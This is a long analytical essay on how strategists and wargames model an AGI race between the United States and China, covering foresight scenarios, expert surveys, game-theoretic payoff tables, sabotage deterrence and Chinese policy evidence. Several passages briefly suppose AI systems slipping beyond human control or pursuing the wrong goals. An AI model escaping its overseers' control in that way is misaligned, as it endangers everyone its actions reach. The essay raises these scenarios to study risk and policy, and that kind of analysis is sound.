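The Atlantic Council's *Global Foresight 2025* (2025) also contains three short stories about the world of 2035, which Engelke, Lindsay and Saffo published separately as *Three worlds in 2035*. The stories are based on trends in geopolitics, the economy, population, the environment, technology and society, and the three writers say they aren't predictions. Two of the stories involve AI, but AGI doesn't appear in any of them.

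AI matters most in "The reluctant international order". In 2029 a doomsday cult uses AI and synthetic biology to make a deadlier, more contagious smallpox. Intelligence services and Interpol stop the release at the last minute. The scare leads the United States, China and Russia to help create an agency for AI and biology, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Its members include technology companies and scientific organisations.

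RAND's Viral Uplift game starts from a similar danger, but its governments race to acquire such weapons instead of cooperating. Neither story is evidence of how governments would really react, because the writers chose the reaction in both. Still, the comparison suggests that governments may be more likely to cooperate when an attacker threatens them all equally and fails, as the cult does, because none of them then gains from the attack or has a pandemic to blame on a rival.

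In "Climate of fear", AI is mainly a consumer of electricity. Its data centres push up energy demand while countries struggle to cut emissions, and some technology companies move into nuclear power. India also uses autonomous technologies such as drones to police its borders against migrants.

"China ascendant" is more interesting for this subject because it leaves AI out. China becomes the strongest country by every measure, including technology, while the United States turns inward. Beijing gains control of Taiwan without firing a shot, through sabotage, cyber operations, propaganda and political pressure. The resulting world is much like the one in RAND's Authoritarian Advantage, where the cause is AGI, which suits governments that watch their citizens closely. In the Council's version, better American AI might not help much, because Washington has lost interest in its allies and didn't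 respond when China put pressure on Taiwan. An official who had read only RAND's version might conclude that winning at AI would prevent such a future.

The 2026 edition has no scenarios of this kind. The Council works on AI policy elsewhere, and its president, Frederick Kempe, lists a June 2026 roadmap for strengthening American AI capacity among its publications. But *Global Foresight* mentions AGI only in one reported survey result and some staff remarks, and does not describe what would follow from AGI.

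### AI as a trend, AGI as a premise

A general study can identify effects of AI that writers who start from AGI tend to miss. In the 2026 edition, for instance, Dominique Ramsawak of the Atlantic Council warns that AI trained mostly on Western, English-language material may erase small cultures by leaving them out or reducing them to stereotypes, such as beaches, rum and steelpan for the Caribbean. This probably matters to the governments of small island states, which have votes at the United Nations, though it may not matter to readers concerned with the balance of power between Washington and Beijing.

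Treating AI as a trend lets people avoid thinking through what it would do to everything else. In the 2026 survey, 58 percent of respondents expected AGI and 58 percent expected China to be the top economic power. The share who expected both could be anywhere from 16 percent (58 + 58 − 100) to 58 percent, so these totals don't show whether people who expect AGI are more or less confident about China. Aylward and colleagues make such comparisons on other subjects, finding, for example, that respondents who expect the United States to lead militarily are also more likely to expect its alliances to last. The same comparison could be made for AGI with the existing data.

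Two other surveys cover advanced AI directly. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security*, the median respondent's best guess for AGI was 2032. A third of respondents expected AI to be irreversibly beyond human control within ten years. Mauro (2026) reports in *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* that the survey covered 111 practitioners and policymakers.

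The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) surveyed 350 foreign-policy experts about who would have the most capable AI by 2035 and who would govern it. Brandt and Segal write in *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future* that the experts disagreed about most things but agreed that nobody was ready to govern what might be coming. CFR's *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power* reports that nearly 70 percent expected frontier AI companies to gain more political leverage from the technology than any other nonstate actors.

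These answers suggest much more worry than the Atlantic Council survey, in which 56 percent of respondents expect AI to do more good than harm. The difference is probably due in part to the questions. Someone can think AI will be good for the world on balance and also that people may lose control of it, but has no occasion to mention loss of control unless asked. The surveys also reached different people at different times, so it is unclear how much of the difference comes from the questions.

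The Council could measure this with CSIS's method, by asking a random half of its next respondents to assume that AGI arrives in 2030 and then asking everyone the same questions about Taiwan, alliances and world war. With more than 200 people in each half, a difference of ten points or so would probably be detectable. The results would still only be opinion, but they would show which of these strategists' expectations depend on AGI.

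## The assumption of a race that the first to AGI wins

Strategists who agreed that AGI would arrive in 2030 could still disagree about whether it mattered who built it first. Most national-security writing on AGI describes a race between the United States and China, and the word "race" combines four claims:

- AGI has a finish line that people can recognise.
- The country that crosses it first makes a decisive gain.
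- The gain lasts, even after other countries build AGI too.
- The rival's leaders believe all of this and act on it.

People often accept some of these claims and reject others, so two analysts who both warn about "the race" may want quite different policies. In the collection on the AGI race by Kreps and colleagues, the editors let each contributor define "race."

### Who accepts which claim

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND study by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), assumes that exactly one country develops AGI and that the contest then ends. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay for the same RAND centre, Mazarr expects no such moment and thinks superintelligence will emerge from "a thousand incremental steps", transforming some fields long before others.

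*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) makes the strongest claim about what a country would gain by winning the race. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang co-founded the data company Scale AI. They compare a country that alone had superintelligence to the conquistadors facing the Aztecs. The political scientist James Fearon, writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, replies in effect that the Aztecs had no nuclear weapons.

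Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, two other contributors to the collection, doubt that a lead would last. They expect the major powers to reach each milestone at nearly the same time, and they expect any leader to be unsure how far ahead it is. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a RAND paper (Jackson, 2026), describes a marathon as well as a sprint. In the marathon, countries accumulate the gains from AI minus the losses from accidents, misuse and disruption. According to the paper, a country that lost the sprint could still pull ahead if it was slightly better at withstanding accidents.

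Abraham and colleagues assume that both governments see the same benefits and risks. In the same collection, Karl Mueller of RAND points out that China's leaders might be content to let the Americans reach AGI first and then copy them.

The belief that the first to AGI wins can do as much harm if it is false as if it is true. Mitre called this danger "instability". In RAND's Two Moonshots game, believing in a first-mover advantage was enough to make players give more aggressive advice.

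### When a race is a prisoner's dilemma

The mathematicians Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher developed the prisoner's dilemma at RAND in 1950. In the usual story, police question two suspects separately. Each does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both stay silent than if they both betray.

Suppose the United States and China each choose between restraint and racing, with made-up payoffs for how well each country does. Each gets 3 if both show restraint and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 1. If either races, a shared danger, *c*, also reduces both payoffs, because a pandemic or an AI that nobody controls would harm both countries. Each cell gives the American payoff and then the Chinese one.

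| | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| The United States restrains | 3, 3 | 1 − *c*, 4 − *c* |
| The United States races | 4 − *c*, 1 − *c* | 2 − *c*, 2 − *c* |

When there is no danger, *c* is 0. If China restrains, the United States gets 4 by racing and 3 by restraining. If China races, the United States gets 2 by racing and 1 by restraining. Racing is better in both cases, and the same is true for China. Both countries therefore race and get 2, although each would get 3 if both restrained. They also both race at any danger below 1.

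Now suppose *c* is greater than 1. If China restrains, the United States' payoff from racing is less than 3, so it prefers restraint. If China races, the United States suffers the danger anyway and still does better by racing. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are now both stable, since neither country can gain by changing course alone. Game theorists call this a coordination game. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an online essay, calls this type of game a "stag hunt", in which two hunters can catch a stag together, but one who expects the other to leave is better off chasing a rabbit.

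In a coordination game, the United States' decision depends on how much it trusts China to hold back. Compared with racing, restraint gains the United States *c* − 1 if China also holds back and loses it 1 if China races. If *p* is the probability that China holds back, the expected gain from restraint is *p*(*c* − 1) − (1 − *p*), or *pc* − 1. Restraint is therefore worthwhile only if *p* is greater than 1/*c*. With a danger (*c*) of 1.25, the United States would need to be more than 80 percent sure that China would hold back. With a danger of 4, just over 25 percent would be enough.

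The dilemma can also disappear when racing carries no danger. If *c* is 0 again and the payoff for racing alone falls from 4 to 2.5, perhaps because the rival can copy the technology within months, a country that expects restraint from its rival prefers restraint, which yields 3. Trust matters again, because holding back is the better choice only for a country that is more than two-thirds sure its rival will do the same. If falling behind also did less harm, so that a country that held back alone got 2.5 instead of 1, restraint would be the better choice even against a rival that raced, because mutual racing yields only 2.

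The two governments may disagree about the danger. Suppose Washington thinks *c* is 0.5 and Beijing thinks it is 2. Washington races whatever Beijing does. Beijing would prefer mutual restraint, but if it knows Washington will race, it does better by racing too. One government's belief in the prize is enough to start a race, unless the other government thinks it can easily follow the leader.

### RAND's study of the dilemma

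Abraham and colleagues build a more careful version of this game. Each country chooses a baseline pace or an accelerated pace that gives less attention to risk. Even at the baseline pace, both countries are trying to build AGI. The first to succeed receives a payoff of *A*, and the other receives a smaller payoff, *B*, from adopting the technology later. If both choose the same pace, they have equal chances of winning. If only one accelerates, the other's chance of winning falls from a half to *x*. Any acceleration lowers both countries' payoffs by *c*.

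A country that accelerates alone improves its chance of winning by 0.5 − *x*, and winning is worth *A* − *B* more than losing. The gain from accelerating is therefore (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*). The countries face a prisoner's dilemma if this gain is larger than *c* and a coordination game if it is smaller.

For example, suppose winning is worth 100, losing is worth 20, and the slower country has a 30 percent chance of winning. Accelerating alone raises a country's chance from 50 to 70 percent, which is worth 0.2 × 80, or 16. A danger of 10 wouldn't stop either country from accelerating, but a danger of 20 could. A 5 percent chance of a disaster with a harm of 400 would produce a danger of 20.

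When both countries accelerate in this model, each still has an even chance of winning, so accelerating only adds danger. In a prisoner's dilemma, that danger can't be larger than the gain from accelerating alone, which is 16 in the example. A fairly hopeful implication is that more dangerous races are coordination games, which the two countries could avoid if both recognised the danger and could check what the other was doing. Abraham and colleagues therefore put great weight on verification.

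They also consider a race that lasts many rounds, with some chance in each that AGI arrives and ends the game. Until then, both countries benefit from ordinary progress in AI. If one country breaks an agreement and accelerates, the other can respond by accelerating permanently, and the threat of losing future benefits may deter both from breaking it. The threat is much stronger when AGI is far away. If the chance of AGI is 5 percent a year, the countries can expect about 19 years of benefits before it arrives, compared with one year if the chance is 50 percent.

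This suggests that governments should make agreements before AGI looks close. But the threat works best if both countries earn more in the meantime from baseline development than from acceleration. That is doubtful, since much of the money going into AI comes from people who expect faster development to pay off well before AGI.

Abraham and colleagues call their model "mathematically neutral". The algebra is neutral, but the set-up is less so because it assumes that there will be one winner and that winning is better than coming second. The model can therefore show what follows from a first-mover advantage, but not whether one exists. The study's listed limitations, any of which could change the result, include the possibility that the second mover does better, that the two governments see the risks differently, and that companies and other countries matter too.

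### Root's sequence of games

Root's models, which RAND published in June 2026, also involve only the United States and China. They start with a single prisoner's dilemma in which the hostile choice is sabotage. Mutual cooperation produces the most economic growth, but each country does better by sabotaging the other, so both choose sabotage.

Root then adds three complications: the "wonder weapons" from Mitre and Predd's list, repeated play, and the option of striking first. Each gives the two countries more reason to compete and makes the situation less stable. Root waits until the end to add dangers that accumulate over time, such as misuse, AI that pursues the wrong goals, and the spread of AGI to more actors. These could give Washington and Beijing a reason to cooperate on nonproliferation.

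Repeated play makes matters worse in Root's sequence, whereas Abraham and colleagues find that it can help. It helps when a country that cheats can expect punishment in a later round. It does harm when a lead gained in one round makes later rounds easier to win, because each round is then worth more than its own prize. To learn which model is closer to reality, a government would have to find out whether leads in AI grow or shrink over time.

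In both RAND papers, the rivals cooperate largely because they fear AI. They could also cooperate if winning the race gained them less, so it matters a good deal what AGI would actually let its owner do.

### What AGI could do to a nuclear power

Fearon thinks AGI could do much less for the country that gets it first than people fear. North Korea has a tiny economy and 7 percent of the population of the United States, but its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. A country with AGI might gain enormous wealth and excellent drone swarms, but it still couldn't safely invade an enemy that could destroy several of its cities.

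To change this, AGI would have to enable either a completely disarming strike or a nearly perfect defence. The strike would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers and bombers at about the same time, and nobody could test it in advance. An attacker with an independent 99 percent chance of destroying each of 100 weapons would destroy them all only about 37 percent of the time. The defender could make the task harder by using decoys or disconnecting its command systems from outside networks. Faced with a perfect missile shield, it could smuggle bombs into the attacker's cities. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that missile defences couldn't stop, and concern about American missile defence appears to be part of the reason.

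This is a strong argument against the idea that a weapon could give its owner control of the world. It is weaker for conflicts in which national survival isn't at stake. Fearon accepts that an early user of AGI might seize some marginal territory, and that better targeting could help China disable American forces at the start of an attack on Taiwan. The argument also offers little reassurance to countries that have neither nuclear weapons nor a nuclear-armed ally.

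Fearon concedes that an AGI able to control people's minds would defeat all these defences, but considers such an AGI fanciful. Fearon argues that analysts cannot usefully discuss policy if they may imagine any power that physics allows. Fearon thinks the likelier dangers are terrorists who use AI to make biological weapons, and propaganda that destroys trust within a society. These would hurt the country that built AGI as well as its rival. In the terms of the illustration, this view makes the prize smaller and the shared danger larger, and both changes favour restraint.

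### What leaders believe, and how fast they should go

Mueller agrees that the fear of a disarming strike could cause a war even if such a strike were impossible. For the race to lead to war, leaders would need a motive to attack and would have to decide that attacking was a good idea. Mueller focuses on that decision and describes three ways to change it. A country can protect its AI industry by hiding, hardening and duplicating its facilities. It can also threaten to retaliate, or reassure its rival so that the rival would rather live with the country's progress than fight.

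These approaches partly conflict, because a country that makes its data centres harder to attack can't also leave them exposed to show good faith. Threats also don't deter a saboteur who expects never to be identified. Mueller therefore favours measures with few such side effects, including better ways to find out who carried out an attack. Mueller also recommends that a country leading in AGI avoid exaggerating its military potential. That would cost nothing, but AI companies want to impress investors, and Mueller notes that they influence perceptions far more than the government does. Frelinger and Mueller's later Rideout strategy doesn't aim to win the race.

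Sarah Kreps and Miles Brundage disagree about speed. Kreps wants to get quickly through the uncertain years before AGI. She compares them to 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union knew little about each other's capabilities and went through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. She thinks AGI might also help governments make fewer mistakes by simulating how a rival would interpret a blockade or sanctions.

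The argument that a faster race would be safer because it offers more clarity depends on the rivals being able to follow each other's progress, for instance through published test results or the amount of computing power they use. Kreps admits that a country that was open about its AI could lose out to a secretive one, which is itself a prisoner's dilemma. If neither country will be open, a faster race offers little of that clarity.

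Brundage, who previously worked on policy at OpenAI, thinks unrestrained competition leads to carelessness. In 2023, AI companies sometimes held back a finished model for many months. By 2025, they typically gave outside testers a few days to a few weeks. The policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all said they might relax their safeguards if competitors did. Brundage fears armed forces will behave the same way, and that automated systems could escalate a "flash war" before anyone could intervene.

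Kreps and Brundage disagree partly about timing. Kreps expected full AGI to take 15 to 30 years, which would leave a long and dangerous period of uncertainty. Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. If that is roughly right, the uncertain period will be short anyway, so there is little reason to accept more risk to shorten it. Brundage also has evidence of how competition has affected testing, whereas the benefits Kreps describes depend on technology and agreements that don't exist yet.

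Vaynman and Volpe consider how countries that expect to stay closely matched could cooperate. They think a traditional treaty on AI would fail because military and civilian systems are so similar. To tell them apart, inspectors would need to see the code and data, which would reveal military and commercial secrets. Vaynman and Volpe instead propose a "cartel" of leading states and companies that would make military AI recognisably different from civilian AI, for example with special hardware or digital watermarks. Companies would join to keep access to government customers and profitable markets.

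Such a cartel makes sense only to members who don't expect to win outright. A government that thought it was a year from permanent dominance would have no reason to label its weapons for its rivals' benefit. The scheme also does little about an accident with a civilian model. Brundage's proposal covers that case better because it calls for common safety standards, with checks based partly on tracking advanced chips, which few companies can make.

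### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues think superintelligence would be decisive, so they want to stop any country from pursuing it alone. They call their proposal Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state tried to gain a monopoly on superintelligence, its rivals would sabotage the project. They might secretly degrade a model's training or physically damage the data centres. Since every government would expect this, none would try.

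The rivals would have a reason to act whether or not the project succeeded, because its makers might use the AI to dominate everyone else, or lose control of it and leave it a possible threat to everyone. Hendrycks and colleagues combine the threat of such action with efforts to keep dangerous AI and advanced chips away from terrorists, and with investment to keep the United States competitive.

In the illustration, sabotage works by making racing alone less rewarding. Suppose again that there is no shared danger, and that a country whose project is sabotaged ends up with 1 instead of 4. If sabotage succeeds with probability *s*, racing alone yields 4 − 3*s* on average, which is less than the 3 from mutual restraint whenever *s* is above one-third. The threat of sabotage could therefore deter a country from racing alone even if most attempts failed.

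RAND's Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr replied the same month in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (2025). In Mazarr's later summary, they objected that the threat isn't credible because neither country could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. They also saw no obvious point at which to attack, and thought intelligence about the rival's progress would rarely be good enough to justify a war. A country that reached superintelligence before anyone noticed could use it to block the attack. Each side would also watch the other with near-paranoid intensity, and a mistake could start the war that the policy was meant to prevent.

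The number of sites is a good objection to missile strikes but a weaker one to covert sabotage, which might need to affect only one training run. Knowing when to act is a more serious problem, and AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) also focuses on it. In the illustration, suppose a rival correctly sabotages half of all bids for dominance but also attacks some countries that are showing restraint. If it wrongly attacks a restrained country with probability *f*, restraint is worth 3 − 2*f* to that country, while racing is worth 2.5. Once *f* is above a quarter, the country may as well race, because restraint gives it too little protection.

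Mazarr also argues that MAIM rests on a misreading of the Cold War. Nuclear peace depended on neither side being able to disarm the other, so neither had much to gain by striking first, whereas MAIM requires both sides to stay ready to strike first. Under Mazarr's alternative, "Resilient Equilibrium", the United States and China would promise not to attack each other's AI programmes. The United States would also improve its intelligence, keep investing in AI to avoid falling far behind, and prepare its infrastructure and people for AI-driven attacks and accidents.

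This is a better plan if superintelligence arrives gradually, and many of its precautions would be useful anyway. But if one country made a sudden leap, the promises would probably mean little to a government that expected to be defenceless within weeks. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford says one of MAIM's basic premises is that the first country to build superintelligence would dominate the world. If Fearon is right that nuclear weapons rule this out, there is much less reason to risk a war over a rival's data centre.

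### Invention and adoption

Mitre's testimony had already cited evidence that adopting a military technology well matters more than inventing it. *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes a broader case, comparing AI to electricity and the internet, which it regards as both transformative and normal.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) restated the argument in November in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but think its effects will be limited by how fast people and organisations change. For example, AI may discover promising drugs much faster, but clinical trials still take years. They see such bottlenecks as problems to work on, and ask whether regulators could speed up testing without making it less safe.

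A country with the better model could therefore lose the race to one with better institutions. Suppose one country builds AGI now and needs ten years to put it to use across its economy. A rival that builds it a year later but needs only five years to adopt it will finish four years earlier.

Fearon makes a similar point about the armed forces, where thousands of people with conflicting interests would have to agree on how to change their work. The main military advantage may therefore go to the country that does most to reform its defence industry.

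People who expect rapid AI-driven research argue that even a short lead could be valuable. Once AI can do AI research, it can help build a better AI, which can do the next round of research faster. This is called recursive self-improvement. If AI made research ten times faster, a six-month lead would be equivalent to five years of progress at the old rate. According to Kapoor and colleagues, many AI chief executives believe superintelligence would also remove the bottlenecks. It might design robots that build factories in weeks, or simulations good enough to replace some clinical trials.

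The follower would presumably speed up too when it automated its own research, so the leader might still have only six months to use its advantage. That is too short to rebuild an army or an electricity grid, but it could be long enough to break into a rival's networks or interfere with its AI programme. Whether AI-driven research would make the first country to reach AGI the winner therefore depends largely on how much that country could achieve with software alone, and on whether its rival could repair the damage.

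Kapoor and colleagues take the possibility of recursive self-improvement seriously and test for it by giving AI agents long, open-ended research projects instead of tasks with easily checked answers. In their first results, expert reviewers clearly rejected the agents' papers. Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on checkable work and on open-ended work, and plan to repeat the tests as models improve.

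The result is evidence against fully automated research with the tested models, but it doesn't rule out a large acceleration. Much AI research has a clear score, such as how accurately a model predicts text or how quickly a program runs. AI could transform that part of the work while people still chose the questions, and a country ahead in such research might extend its lead for some time. The adoption objection remains strong for economic growth and conventional weapons. It is weakest for cyberweapons, where a lead would also be especially hard for a rival to see.

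## How the scenarios model China's decisions

Scenarios about an AI race assume that China's leaders believe they are in one. In the American scenarios and games, an American analyst nearly always decides what those leaders believe and do next. This risks mirror-imaging, which means assuming that a rival thinks as you would.

*Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Heuer, 1999), written for CIA analysts, describes mirror-imaging as a way of filling gaps in knowledge. Analysts who don't know what a foreign government will do assume it will do what the United States would do in its place. Heuer treats any reasoning that begins "if I were" a foreign leader as a warning sign. One of his examples is India's 1998 nuclear tests, which American intelligence failed to predict even though the party that had just come to power had promised nuclear weapons in its manifesto. The retired admiral who reviewed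 the failure blamed an "everybody-thinks-like-us" mindset.

Harry Krejsa of Carnegie Mellon asked a CNAS panel in spring 2025 why the AI contest hadn't already done more damage. "If I were Xi Jinping", he said, even a tenuous American lead in AI would be "nearly intolerable". Rinehart (2025), in *China's AI Strategy*, took the question as a sign of how far apart the United States and China are, because Chinese policy puts adoption ahead of AGI. Krejsa's guess is a reasonable place to start, but it becomes mirror-imaging if nobody checks it against what Xi's government says and does.

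Where American officials worked and studied also influenced their beliefs about AGI. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces the October 2022 controls on chip exports partly to officials who had overlapped at one Washington research centre and in the White House science office. One of them had studied existential risk at Oxford. After ChatGPT's release, senior members of the Biden administration grew more worried about AGI. Chinese officials had different colleagues and read different things, so they could easily have reached different conclusions.

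Scenarios can also treat China as a single decision-maker. Root's models, like the simpler payoff tables, have one player per country, but China's AI work involves ministries, provinces and competing companies. In *Intelligence Rising*, a game about the AI race, separate teams play companies and governments. According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* (2025), the game's developers found that companies in the game often stressed safety to governments while giving it low priority internally. A model with one player per country can't produce that result, which would matter a great deal to anyone negotiating with Beijing about what Chinese companies do.

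### Who decides for Beijing in the games

In RAND's published games, China's decisions are scripted. Every player in Robot Insurgency takes the role of a member of the US Principals Committee. Smith and colleagues chose the analysts among the players for their familiarity with AI, AI policy and the consequences for national security, and don't list knowledge of China as a criterion. Some players probably knew about China anyway, but they couldn't use that knowledge to make decisions for Beijing.

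In Two Moonshots, the game that Predd and colleagues describe, RAND's designers decided in advance that China would launch a crash programme. The players argued over whether to slow China or seek an understanding with it, but they never learned how China would have responded, because the second turn is about an American company. In Viral Uplift, the game that Shenk and colleagues describe, the script also specified in advance that several governments would try to get AI-designed pathogens.

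The findings about the United States hold despite this limitation. Washington, for example, needs a list of which equipment to disconnect in a cyberattack whatever Beijing is thinking. The findings about China are much weaker. All four Robot Insurgency groups wanted a back channel to Beijing, but no participant could refuse to answer it on Beijing's behalf, or demand chips in return for cooperation. Running the game more often doesn't help, because each run produces more American reactions to the same Chinese decision.

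It is reasonable for RAND to script China's decisions, because it wants to find out what Washington lacks, and a team free to choose China's moves might do something clever that took the discussion elsewhere. But a reader who treats the scripted decision as a finding is making a mistake. An official who has spent two hours responding to a Chinese crash programme may well leave thinking such a programme is more likely, even though the game provided no evidence that it is.

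### What the Chinese evidence supports

Stokes's report for CNAS interprets Chinese policy on AGI through four lenses and concludes that the reality is a "messy and still-developing mix" of all four. AGI might never become Beijing's central aim. This conclusion is sensible but hard to use in a scenario, because the writer has to choose specific actions for China.

Heuer points out that evidence consistent with every theory doesn't help in choosing between them. A doctor can infer from a high temperature that a patient is ill, but it is little help in deciding which illness, because so many illnesses cause one. Similarly, evidence about China is useful here only if it would look different in a country racing to AGI than in one trying to spread useful AI through its economy.

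The Jamestown Foundation (2025) argues that AGI is part of state policy, citing local AGI initiatives since 2020 and the AI+ plan that the State Council, China's cabinet, issued in August 2025. On this reading, the party wants breakthroughs so that it controls general intelligence for itself, and wants wide adoption because that supports its legitimacy and makes money. The two aims reinforce each other, so evidence of adoption doesn't show that China isn't racing toward AGI.

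Kyle Chan, a China specialist at Brookings, told a House committee in April that Chinese policymakers aim to use AI as a powerful general-purpose technology, not to achieve AGI (Chan 2026, *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*). American Affairs calls this view, which likens AI to electricity, perhaps the most influential one in Chinese policy and practice.

Part of the disagreement is about translation. The Chinese term *tongyong rengong zhineng* can mean AGI, but it can also mean "general-purpose AI", and official documents often use it for ordinary things. When the city of Beijing published measures to promote it in 2023, they covered computing power, data, models and applications, much like any other AI policy. The best-known targets in the AI+ plan are also about use, with the government aiming for new AI devices and agents to exceed 70 percent penetration by 2027 and 90 percent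 by 2030. These targets are some evidence for Chan's reading, because a government racing to AGI might set them too but would have no particular need to.

Even if China wanted AGI, it might not pursue it the way American companies do. Supporters of "embodied AI", which the Fifteenth Five-Year Plan mentions, tend to doubt that ever-larger language models will lead to AGI. They expect more from robots and self-driving cars that learn from the physical world. American agencies that watched only for huge data centres could miss this kind of progress. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* similarly warns that fixating on the sources of America's lead overlooks China's own strengths.

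Chinese companies talk about AGI more like Silicon Valley companies do. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said that the company is aiming for AGI, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in September 2025 that AGI was certain and superintelligence the ultimate goal. Such statements also attract engineers and investors, so they are weak evidence of what a company will do, and weaker evidence of what the state wants. But they suggest a scenario that RAND's published games leave out, in which a Chinese company reaches AGI before the party has decided what to do about it.

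Spending is a better, though limited, indication of whether China is racing to AGI. According to Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* (2026), Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft have announced $650 billion of AI spending for this year, an average of $163 billion each. Alibaba's February 2025 plan was to spend 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) over three years, or roughly $18 billion a year. The fictional $200 billion programme in Two Moonshots would be very large by Chinese standards, but it is less than a third of what the four American companies plan to spend this year. The Wire China's *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are* (2025) reaches the conclusion stated in its title.

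Another possible explanation for the gap is that Chinese companies can't buy all the chips they want. Many have rented computing power from data centres abroad, where they could use Nvidia's chips without importing them, but a US rule of November 2026 on remote access to chips restricts this too. A slowdown after the rule would therefore be weak evidence of what China wants, since a company short of chips can look much the same from outside as one with modest aims.

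Diplomacy, including the channel for AI talks that Trump and Xi agreed to set up in May 2026, is even harder to interpret. A China focused on adoption would welcome such talks for stability, but a China that was racing and behind might also welcome them to slow the leader down. The channel will provide better evidence of China's aims if the two sides use it to exchange information they would be reluctant to share, such as early warning of an accident at one of their own laboratories.

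In a July speech, Xi presented Beijing as the leader of a new global order for AI. CSIS's *Red Kraken* describes the speech as a declaration that China intends to dominate the United States in the AI race. That is a large inference, because a government can want to write the rules, sell the systems and chair the meetings without trying to build AGI first. China has sought that sort of influence in other technologies.

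The public evidence suggests that the Chinese government puts AI adoption first and tolerates or encourages companies with larger ambitions. It doesn't rule out a secret programme, but one big enough to matter would need so many scarce chips and well-known engineers that other Chinese companies would notice losing them.

### Where the two countries' interests overlap

RAND has also published a paper on the incentives for conflict, competition and cooperation. In a newsletter about the paper, RAND says that AGI could make conflict between the two countries more likely, but could also give both a reason to reduce the risk. The researchers think some cooperation would probably help both sides avoid bad outcomes, but they don't expect it to happen by itself, and they call for deliberate and careful diplomacy.

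The incentives look different for each of the five problems Mitre and Predd list. Wonder weapons give the strongest reason to compete, since it would be disastrous for a rival to have a decisive weapon. That reason applies only to a government that thinks such weapons are possible. Slower shifts in military and economic power also encourage competition, but they leave time to copy the leader, so the case for fighting is weaker.

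AI systems that nobody controls threaten both China and the United States, and so do amateurs with pathogens. Beijing can want fewer pandemics without accepting any American theory about AGI. Secrecy makes cooperation difficult, because an official who explains how an AI model helped someone make a virus may also reveal how good the model is or how to repeat the attack. Both governments also have an interest in reducing instability, since each gains if the other knows it isn't about to attack, even when they agree on nothing else.

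Beijing's view of AI affects how Washington should open talks. A government that sees AI as a general-purpose technology like electricity might be puzzled by a proposal to share control of superintelligence, or might conclude from it that the Americans are close to a breakthrough. A proposal about reporting dangerous misuse would make sense to both sides whatever they believe about AGI.

### China as Japan in 1941

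Mushroom Cloud Computing, one of RAND's eight AGI futures, models China's decision on Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor. China sees the American lead growing and takes drastic action.

In July 1941, after Japan moved into southern Indochina, the United States froze Japanese assets, and oil shipments soon stopped. Japan bought about 80 percent of its oil from the United States and had stocks for perhaps two years, or less in a major war. Its navy grew weaker every month it waited, while American shipyards were building a fleet that Japan couldn't match. Japan's leaders hoped that crippling the American fleet would give them time to seize the oil they needed in the Dutch East Indies.

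China's position differs in ways that give its government much better options than war. Chips keep working for years, unlike the oil that ships burn, so a country that loses its supply can go on using the chips it has. China also makes some chips of its own, and Washington has allowed sales of Nvidia's H200 even while tightening other controls. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* puts the gap between the best American and Chinese models at roughly two to three months, down from 12–14. AI Frontiers' *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI* calls China an "aggressive fast follower" whose companies do nearly as well at a fraction of the cost.

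War would also be a poor way for China to get the chips it lacks. Japan could hope to pump oil from captured wells, but Taiwan's chip factories depend on foreign machines, materials and maintenance, and might not survive an invasion in working order. China could still attack to deny the chips to the United States, which would put the two countries on more equal terms by making both poorer. The Japanese precedent doesn't fit that motive well, because Japan wanted the oil for itself.

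China also differs from Japan in having nuclear weapons. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon argues that a nuclear-armed state can answer threats to its vital interests by raising the risk of nuclear war. Falling behind in AI would therefore leave China less exposed than Japan was, and attacking the United States would be far more dangerous.

These are good reasons for China not to attack, but American officials also had good reasons to think that Japan wouldn't attack. Dean Acheson, the State Department official who did much to make the oil embargo total, believed that no rational Japanese could expect an attack to end in anything but disaster for Japan. Japan attacked anyway, and the war did end in disaster for it. Its leaders had compared war with a slow decline that they found humiliating, a comparison Acheson had not made. So an analyst who infers Chinese restraint from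 an American list of costs may be mirror-imaging too.

Mueller, writing in the same collection, thinks a preventive attack would be most tempting to leaders who believe that falling behind threatens their state's survival or its place as a leading power. The comparison with Japan is therefore most useful as a reason to find out whether Chinese leaders see the AI contest that way. The teams in *Intelligence Rising* sometimes did. Axios reports that governments that felt behind sometimes turned to military action to stop the leading country from deploying its AI. But the players may have been acting out a story they already knew, possibly the one about Japan.

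### Planning for a race that may not exist

Defence planners can accept all of this and still prepare for China to race, because its leaders can change their intentions in a single Politburo meeting and a secure data centre takes years to build. Preparing for a race that never comes would waste some money, but failing to prepare for a real one could be catastrophic. India's tests show that doubting a rival's stated ambitions can be as wrong as exaggerating them.

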